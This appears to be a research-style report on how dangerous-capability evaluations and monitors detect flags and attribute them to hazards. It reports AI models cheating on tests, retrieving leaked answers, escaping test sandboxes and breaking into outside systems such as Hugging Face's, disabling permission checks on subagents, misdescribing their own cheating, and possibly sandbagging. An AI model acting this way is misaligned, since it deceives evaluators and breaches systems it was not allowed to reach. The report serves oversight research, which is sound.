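# Whether dangerous-capability evaluations can attribute flagged anomalies to specific hazards

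## What a flag shows and what it leaves unexplained

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test, or more often a set of tests, of whether an AI model could help to cause severe harm, either by assisting someone who intends it or by acting on its own. Most of the models tested are large language models, general-purpose systems that learn from very large amounts of text and code and can now write software, plan experiments and operate a computer. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models before release and, increasingly, during training. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run tests, as do academic groups and independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests how well models carry out realistic tasks without human help.

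OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy by which the company decides when a model needs stronger safeguards, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Evaluators can't test for harm of that kind directly, so they measure something earlier on the way to it. A hazard is a specific route to severe harm, such as help with a known biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington research institute, counts an impressive skill as a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm. Which constraints matter depends on who is using the model. A model that explains uranium enrichment cannot supply the centrifuges, so it does little for a novice and possibly a good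 deal for a state that already has a nuclear industry.

A typical suite has four components:

- Question sets test what a model knows, often in multiple-choice form and with automatic marking.
- Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, for instance a practice network to break into, and record how far it gets.
- In expert red-teaming, specialists try by hand to draw dangerous help out of the model.
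- Uplift studies recruit human participants, give some of them the model and compare the results. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task (in practice, a safe stand-in for one) with the model than with the tools they already have.

Some of these methods take more resources than others. OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every model that its policy covers, and sets in advance the score that would indicate a dangerous level. The more demanding methods, such as red-teaming, laboratory studies and outside assessments, belong to its "deep dives", which the company's safety advisers can request when they want more evidence. A warning will therefore usually come from the automated tests, while most of the evidence about its cause has to come from the deep dives, which are optional.

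### The hazards that developers name

OpenAI tracks three areas most closely: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. For each area, its policy sets capability thresholds that require stronger safeguards. A capability is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk and "Critical" if it creates a route to harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI is also researching five other areas: long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, nuclear and radiological threats, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), and the undermining of safeguards. The last two are not themselves routes to mass harm, but they are included because either could make the evidence about all the other areas worthless.

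OpenAI has a second list in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which sets risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) presents it as an account of how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules, with the *Preparedness Framework* still the foundation. Yet that older framework leaves out persuasion, on the grounds that it does not meet the definition of severe harm.

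Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. A September 2025 update (Google DeepMind, 2025) added harmful manipulation, defined as the misuse of a model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It also expanded the framework's treatment of models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The thresholds in Anthropic's counterpart, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include help with chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research.

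These lists will change. OpenAI, whose list is the longest, announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework* to cover training as well as deployment.

### Detection and attribution

A flag is a result or behaviour that an evaluation or monitor marks as unusual enough to need explaining. Detection means establishing that something unusual is present. Attribution, which some writers call identification, means establishing which hazard or harmless cause explains the flag. False attribution means assigning a flag to a hazard that did not produce it, or to a harmless cause when a hazard did.

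Developers often have to act after a flag is raised but before they know what caused it. OpenAI described a monitoring system for its own training runs that examines a model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the flag is false. That may be enough time to find an error in the detector, but it is probably too short to establish why a model did something, so it makes sense that the pause doesn't depend on an explanation.

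Flags come in three kinds, and each leaves a different gap.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that internal tests of Astra, a model then in development, showed significant advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity". Better programming in general would raise both, which makes it hard to attribute the advances to a specific cyber hazard. The company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability, and a policy can require action on that basis alone (precautionary classification). Less than four weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold, meaning that, with suitable tools and access, it could find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance.

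When the flag is **an unusual action**, the evaluator can see what the model did, and the open questions are about why. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. This behavior could be noticed without statistical analysis, but it is much harder to determine whether the models would do the same outside a test, with no score to gain.

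Some flags suggest that a model can do more than it has shown, but not how much more. For example, a model might fail a set of easy questions while passing harder ones on the same subject, or mention in its written reasoning that it is being tested. Deliberate concealment is one possible cause, but the evaluator may also not have found the right way to ask. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release.

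### Four explanations for one flag

Whatever its kind, a flag has four candidate explanations.

It may be an *artefact* of the test itself, such as a broken task, leaked answers or a scoring error. This is possible with most tests in use. Song and colleagues observe that current benchmarks and audits often fail to separate real capabilities from quirks of test-taking. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing models on chemical and biological danger, used a language model to grade how usable other models' harmful answers were. Its grades were 18.4 points higher than those of three human experts on a 100-point scale. The automatic grader ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts, so the researchers use it to rank models but not to estimate absolute risk. A developer who compared the same grades with a fixed alarm level would get flags that the experts'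 grades would not have triggered.

A flag may reflect *general improvement*, meaning that the model has become better at most things, including the dangerous subject. Some rise of this sort should be expected from a new model, because Jin and colleagues found that hazardous knowledge increased within every model family they tested across 41 months of releases.

A flag may reflect a hazard-specific capability that has grown faster than expected from the model's general ability, perhaps because of specialised training data.

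A flag may instead reflect a *propensity*, meaning how readily a model takes an action, as distinct from whether it can. Among the twelve commercial models in the *FUSE* comparison, some with similar hazardous knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted repeated attempts to persuade them to help. That behaviour may also come from the filters companies place around their products rather than from the model itself. At one service, the rate of silently dropped exchanges reached 78.6%, and an evaluator who mistook these for refusals by the model might have overestimated its tendency to refuse.

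General improvement can explain a flag without making it harmless. OpenAI sets its High threshold for biology at meaningful help, measured against the tools available in 2021, that enables someone with a basic technical background to create a known biological or chemical threat. A model that reaches this level by improving at everything has still crossed the threshold. Attribution matters because the remedies differ. Developers need to repair a bad test. To guard against malicious users, they can train the model to refuse, monitor use and restrict access. If the model causes harm unprompted, they need to oversee what it does and limit what it can reach.

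More than one explanation can be true at once, as was probably the case in the Hugging Face break-in. According to a timeline relayed by CSIS, OpenAI accidentally gave models impossible tasks during training some weeks before the break-in. The models used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat, although nobody had told them to conduct cyber operations. OpenAI found out when the activity caused an outage, closed the immediate security holes and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. If the timeline is right, the tests were faulty, but the models were also able to exploit software and ready to do so without permission, and repairing the faults changed neither.

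### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer gives an old and a new model the same 200 virology questions, and an automatic grader marks their short written answers. The old model gets 90 right (45%) and the new one 120 (60%). Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap, which is about three times its standard error, the typical size of random variation in such a comparison. The developer therefore has fairly good evidence of a real difference between the models, but has not yet begun to attribute it to a specific hazard.

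Each explanation can produce exactly these figures. Leaked answers to about 55 of the questions would be enough, because the model would have got 25 of those right anyway and the other 30 account for the whole rise. A drop in refusals could also produce it. If the old model refused 50 questions and the grader marked each refusal as wrong, its 90 correct answers came from 150 attempts, a rate of 60%. If the new model answers all 200 at the same rate, it gets 120 right with no gain in virology knowledge.

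Three more tests help distinguish between the explanations. The developer runs both models on new, unpublished virology questions of equal difficulty, and on harmless biology questions, where the old model scores 50%. In the third test, participants plan a safe stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. One group uses only the internet, a second uses the internet and the old model, and a third uses the internet and the new model.

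| Explanation | Fresh virology questions | Harmless biology questions | Participants with the new model, against those with the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact: leaked answers | Both models near 45% | Both near 50% | No better |
| Artefact: grader favours long answers, and the new model writes longer ones | 45% to 60% again | Also rises | No better, if human experts judge the plans |
| General improvement | 45% to 60% | Rises by a similar margin | Better at the stand-in and at ordinary laboratory planning |
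| Capability specific to virology | 45% to 60% | Both near 50% | Better at the stand-in only |
| Propensity: fewer refusals | 45% to 60%, but equal accuracy on the questions each model answers | Both near 50% | Better with the public versions; no better once both models have their refusals removed |

Testing with fresh questions reveals leaked answers but little else. If the grader favors longer answers, the resulting scores look like general improvement until a person marks the answers. A specific capability and a drop in refusals give the same overall scores on the two question sets, so to tell them apart the developer has to count refusals or repeat the test on versions of the models that do not refuse.

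The human study comes closest to measuring the harm, but a null result is ambiguous, because a model can have real knowledge that doesn't help people complete a practical task. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, access to AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. So even if the invented study finds no uplift, the 15 points may still reflect real knowledge of virology.

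Attribution is harder when a rise in score has several causes. Suppose the new model scores 55% on the fresh virology questions while the old one stays at 45%, and harmless biology rises by 6 points. If a point on one question set is worth a point on the other, which is doubtful, then leaked answers account for 5 of the original 15 points and general improvement for 6, leaving 4 for a specific capability or a change in willingness. But each rise has a standard error of about 5 points if the runs are independent, so the difference between two rises has one of about 7. A remainder of 4 is therefore compatible with no virology-specific gain, or with one that accounts for the entire 10-point rise on the fresh questions. To reduce the standard error of the remainder to 2 points, the developer would need roughly 2,400 expert-written questions in each set.

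## Deciding what counts as unusual

The virology example began with a 15-point rise that the developer thought worth explaining. In a real evaluation suite, someone has to decide for each test, usually in advance, how unusual a result must be before anyone investigates it. The trigger can be a fixed score, a comparison with human experts, a departure from the trend of earlier models, or an automated scan of transcripts, which record what a model wrote, reasoned and did.

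### Fixed scores and expert baselines

Most developers' safety policies describe dangerous levels of capability and compare test results with them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A fixed threshold is attractive because the developer commits to it before seeing the result. But a model's score also depends on the test. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that results can shift with details as small as the arrangement of the answer options. A model could therefore score above or below the threshold because of the test's format.

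Scores just below a threshold are also hard to interpret. In 2025 Anthropic tested how well people could plan tasks related to bioweapons, and Claude Opus 4 raised their success rate 2.5-fold. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that this was just below the threshold for ASL-3, a stricter tier of safeguards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains that the company still could not rule out help at the ASL-3 level, and it released the model under the stricter safeguards. This seems right, since a score just below the threshold is almost the same evidence as one just above it.

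Fixed thresholds also go out of date, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders patch old flaws and new ones appear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that a capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. As of August 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for offensive cyber. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own risks, notes that cyber still led to more of the changes in that assessment than any other subject.

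Comparing a model's raw score with experts' scores makes it easier to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested people with doctorates or similar professional experience to set baselines of 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. A model that scores 45% in biology has therefore done better than the specialists. After two years of testing, AISI reported that leading models had far exceeded the biology baseline. At that point, exceeding the baseline no longer marks a model as unusual, because every new model does it. Because knowledge alone doesn't make a model useful in a laboratory, AISI also tests protocol writing and troubleshooting.

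Evaluators can also compare models by how much expert time they save. In a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the company's second biology threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. Until Anthropic answers, the comparison is useful evidence, but evaluators can't use it to decide when a result should raise an alarm.

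Flags from all these tests are labeled with a specific hazard because the developer chose the hazard first. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, for instance, describes identifying risk domains and then looking for scenarios in each where the model could help someone cause severe harm. A high score on a biology test is therefore recorded as a biology flag, even if it resulted from leaked answers or better reading comprehension.

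### Rule-out and rule-in tests

How much a pass means depends on how a harmless model would do on the same test. A rule-out test is one that any dangerous model should be able to pass, such as a set of basic virology questions, so a failure is good evidence that the model lacks the capability. A pass proves little. A rule-in test is one that only a dangerous model could pass, such as breaking into a well-defended network from start to finish without help, so a pass is strong evidence that the model has the capability. A failure leaves a lot of uncertainty.

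Suppose evaluators think beforehand that there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. With invented pass rates, Bayes' rule gives:

| | Rule-out test | Rule-in test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 99% | 40% |
| Harmless models that pass | 60% | 1% |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 15% | 82% |
| Chance of danger after a failure | 0.3% | 6% |

Many suites consist mostly of rule-out tests because they are cheap, software can often grade them, and nobody has to do anything dangerous. A convincing rule-in test has to come close to the harm itself, which in biology means laboratory work that no responsible evaluator would carry out in full. Precautionary classification, as with Astra, also reduces the demand for rule-in tests, because the developer can act without one.

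This arrangement worked well while models failed the tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research have now saturated: models score too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. Anthropic kept its "low" risk rating in that area, but with noticeably less confidence. Once a model passes every rule-out test, the developer needs a different kind of evidence to either clear the model or confirm a hazard.

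Failure is also less reassuring if the model may be sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks models could sandbag either on human instruction or by their own choice.

### Early warnings at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* provides for "early warning evaluations", which deliberately set an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level. A critical level is the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to mitigate it. A model that reaches the alert threshold may be near the critical level, so the company can investigate before the model gets there.

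Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to the company's statement in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. An early warning should trigger before the critical level, as this one did. But once the alert has been triggered, it cannot show when a later model becomes dangerous, so the company has to rely on its fuller assessment for that.

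In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels prompt proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before it reaches a critical level.

The latest use of the scheme is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026. Google concluded that it could not rule out that, without mitigations, the model was approaching three levels (quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*). Two were critical levels, one for help with high-impact cyberattacks and one for dangerous biological information. The third was the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's potential to evade human oversight.

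Google did not claim that Argon had reached any of the levels, or even that it was definitely approaching them. The warnings accompanied what the company called a significant step up in capability across its safety domains. As with Astra, general improvement could explain the pattern, but so could separate advances in cybersecurity, biology and stealth. Google introduced mitigations despite this uncertainty.

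### Departures from trend

Evaluators can ask whether a model is further ahead than its predecessors' progress would predict, instead of whether it has reached some level. AISI does this for cyber skills with a set of self-contained hacking tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, by timing experts on over a third of the tasks and relying on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time.

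In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year instead of about threefold. Two further models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trend lines. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it is unclear whether they represent an isolated break or a new, faster trend.

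Whether a model departs from the trend depends on which trend line the evaluator uses. AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. If that model lay on both lines, then six months later the 8-month line from November would predict 27 minutes and the 4.7-month line from February would predict 39. A model that managed 35 minutes would be flagged under the November estimate but would fall slightly below the February one.

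The size of the latest departure is hard to measure because the models now solve nearly all of the suite's longest tasks. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the chunks of text that models process). Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time. The earlier trend is better supported, since leaving out any single model keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

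This is good evidence of fast progress but weak evidence about its cause. AISI also analysed METR's results on software engineering, a broader skill, and found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, so most of the cyber trend could come from general progress in programming.

The same model can also seem more or less advanced depending on the cyber test. AISI found that one open-weight model, which anyone can download, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On its cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to sustain a long attack, the same model was closer to Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. If an evaluator saw only one of these results, their idea of what was normal would depend on which one they saw.

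### Scanning transcripts

A scan of transcripts can find behaviour that nobody designed a test for, if it covers the right transcripts. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts from runs in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. But the search missed some transcripts from runs with internet access, and a fourth incident came to light in August.

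Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider scan that followed. A first stage searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of the method, because a scan that missed half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. A web address in a transcript shows at most where a model went, and reviewers still need to work out why.

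Sometimes information from outside the transcript explains a flag better than the text does. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later looked for misuse by having Claude Sonnet 5 check what people had typed for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found a few potentially dual-use conversations, but no clearly concerning misuse.

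Knowing who had written the messages and why explained about 95% of the flags, though it may have wrongly explained a few of them. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Staff read 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts and found nothing clearly concerning. But if 35 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty.

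### How many flags are real

Anthropic also monitors ordinary user conversations with a method it calls self-assessment. After each reply, a short instruction prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. The monitor has run since June 2026 and does not block anything by itself, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

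Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that on Claude Fable 5 the monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful. For high-priority conversations the figure is 94%, and the false-positive rate is 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another automated system rather than detection of confirmed harm, so it excludes harm that both systems miss. If the researchers used the same classifier to count false positives, some of those may be real harm that it overlooked. This is plausible because Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

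Even if these rates hold for truly harmful conversations, most flags can still be false. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful. Among 100,000 conversations, the monitor would flag 78 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 (1%) of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 78 of the 1,077 flags, or about 7%, would be correct. In general, if a share *p* of conversations is harmful, and the monitor flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

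For attribution, Claude also has to name the right kind of harm. The last column of the table is calculated as if it does so for 70% of the real flags, a figure invented for this example.

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Real flags per 100,000 conversations | False flags per 100,000 | Flags that are real | Flags that are real and name the right hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 780 | 990 | 44% | 31% |
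| 1 in 1,000 | 78 | 999 | 7% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Some behaviour that developers look for is at least as rare as the behaviour in the bottom row. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 launched subagents (helper copies that take on part of a task) with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A monitor with the error rates above would raise more than 100 false flags for every real case. Priority scores make reviewing the flags more manageable, as long as real cases tend to score higher.

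Many monitors flag anomalies without attributing them to a specific hazard. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) prompts monitors to judge whether an assistant's action is malicious or harmless, but not to identify the hazard. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* likewise treats the task as a general ability to tell harmful content from harmless content. With these monitors, attribution starts only when someone reads the transcript.

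### What a stricter alarm costs

Developers can reduce false flags by making an alarm harder to trigger, and Anthropic had good reason to do this with its biology filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because malicious users can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. When a writer for Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* asked "What is protein?", the question triggered a switch to a less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the blocks by about 85% in August 2026 while still barring dual-use work such as virology. Whether this was a good trade depends on how many of the queries that now get through are dangerous, which can't be determined from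 the number of blocks.

The same trade-off applies to the self-assessment monitor. Suppose a stricter setting cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, but also cut the catch rate from 78% to 50% (the 0.1% and 50% are invented). If 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful would rise from 7% to 33%. But the monitor would miss 50 of every 100 harmful conversations instead of 22.

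Developers also run many capability tests, which makes false flags more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of raising a flag when nothing has changed, a developer that runs 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one false flag. If it runs the same 20 tests on ten checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during its development, it should expect about ten false flags. These may well come in clusters, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and answer the same questions, so the same chance result can recur across several checkpoints and look like confirmation.

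Testing fewer checkpoints would reduce chance flags, but it could miss real changes. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, including one that no model had completed before.

A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, here 200. In the virology example, where the rise had a standard error of about 5 points, this would raise the alarm threshold from about 8 points to about 17. The 15-point rise that started the investigation would no longer trigger the alarm. If the model had truly improved by 10 points, the original alarm would detect it 64% of the time and the stricter one only 7%.

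It is usually better to keep the sensitive alarm and repeat the flagged tests with fresh questions. A chance result then has to occur twice, so the expected number of false flags falls from ten to about 0.5, while a true 10-point improvement is flagged in both rounds 41% of the time. The developer only has to write new questions for the flagged tests. However, a hazard that doesn't trigger the first alarm is never retested, so that alarm has to be sensitive enough to catch the hazards that matter most.

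## Excluding faults in the test

Repeating a flagged test with fresh questions removes most chance results, but not faults that affect both sets of questions, such as a grader that rejects correct answers. Evaluators therefore need to check the test before they draw conclusions about the model. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend dealing with the test environment first, because problems there can distort any measurement of the model. The checks below follow that advice, starting with the task and ending with the model's reaction to it.

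| Fault | Sign that reveals it | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | The model solves nearly impossible tasks, or its score jumps on one test and no others | Too high |
| Broken or impossible task | Capable models keep failing the same task | Too low |
| Scoring error | Experts disagree with the grader's marks | Either way |
| Cheating | The model succeeds in very few steps, or by a route the task's designers did not intend | Too high if it counts as success, possibly too low if it counts as failure |
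| Harness difference | The model does far worse than on comparable tasks, or its score moves when only the surrounding software changes | Usually too low |
| Refusals counted as inability | The model stops halfway, or fails easy tasks while solving harder ones | Too low |
| Recognition of the test | The model mentions being tested, or acts differently once the clues are gone | Either way |

### Leaked answers

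A model can see a test's answers during training or find them while taking the test. OpenAI discovered that models had seen answers to SWE-bench Verified during training. This test is a set of 500 real software bugs that OpenAI had used to track progress in programming, and a model has to write fixes that pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them depended on a parameter that the problem statement did not explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's later release notes.

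OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem wording for some tasks. This is strong evidence of a leak, but it doesn't show how many points the leak added to the models' scores.

Leaks during the test are easier to measure, because evaluators can close them and run the test again. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI developer Poolside, describes how one of the company's models gained 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, without improving on other benchmarks. The task files contained the software's full edit history, including the reference solution. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that in 63% of its successes on the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8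 Max retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. That figure comes from an AI auditor built by Cursor, a company that sells coding tools. But the model's score, which doesn't depend on the auditor's judgement, also fell sharply once Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access.

Cyber tests have the same weakness. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old transcripts and found GPT-5 downloading a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge and submitting the answer it contained. Such successes were rare. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, estimate that they made up at least 0.3% of that benchmark's transcripts.

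Blocking the internet altogether would also block legitimate uses, such as installing software or reading documentation. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline but lets models in cyber tests install packages and visit approved sites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

### Broken tasks and scoring errors

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found tasks that a perfect programmer could fail. It covered 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the problem statement did not mention, such as a particular function name, while others checked for features that the statement left out.

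That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so it failed about 95. The flawed problems could account for most of those failures, though GPT-5.2 solved some near-impossible tasks, which suggests that models were passing some of the flawed ones. Scores had risen only 6 points in six months, and an evaluator could easily have taken that for a slowdown in the models' progress.

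OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. Five engineers reviewed each one and judged 249 (34.1% of the benchmark) broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

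Some of these faults raise scores. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Subtracting these from the 34.1% judged faulty leaves about 25% whose main fault was something else, usually a hidden requirement or a misleading prompt. If no model could solve those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Either some tasks were less broken than the engineers thought, or models passed them by guessing or already knowing the answer.

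Graders also make simpler mistakes. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grader for CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, marked "light blue" wrong when the expected answer was "blue". Models also earned credit without doing the work, for example by guessing that a paper's p-value was "<0.05".

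Finding such faults usually means reading transcripts, which can be far too long for people to read. Mohl and colleagues built automated scanners to do this. Using GPT-5.4, the scanner for leaked answers caught 70% of the cases that humans confirmed and correctly cleared 84% of the other transcripts. But on CVE-Bench, where models have to exploit known security flaws, the scanners wrongly flagged almost every run, probably because the task involves looking for information that is meant to be off limits. Such scanners may therefore be least reliable on the tests that matter most for cyber hazards.

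People can check for common faults by reading a fairly small number of transcripts. Suppose they catch 80% of the faults in what they read. If they read 75 transcripts and find no faults, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the runs are faulty, because with a fault rate of 5% they would find nothing only about one time in twenty (0.96⁷⁵ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rarer fault takes many more transcripts.

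### Cheating and the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all the models in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tests. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models afterwards was unreliable, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They also often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, so evaluators have to look at what the models did.

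AISI reads transcripts by hand and believes that no cheating has inflated its published results. METR could not conclude the same about its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it evaluated in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, access to its unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. METR began to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time.

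METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory.

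The same data produced three very different time horizons:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are representative |
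| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Sol could have solved all of them honestly |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks of similar length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the four attempts (three out of six) and 70% if cheating counts as success. So tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it or within it, depending on how the evaluator counts cheating.

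METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. The standard method gives the narrowest interval, but it may count Sol as unable to do tasks that it cheated on but could have done honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range that the suite can measure. Only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

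METR still reached a judgement from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

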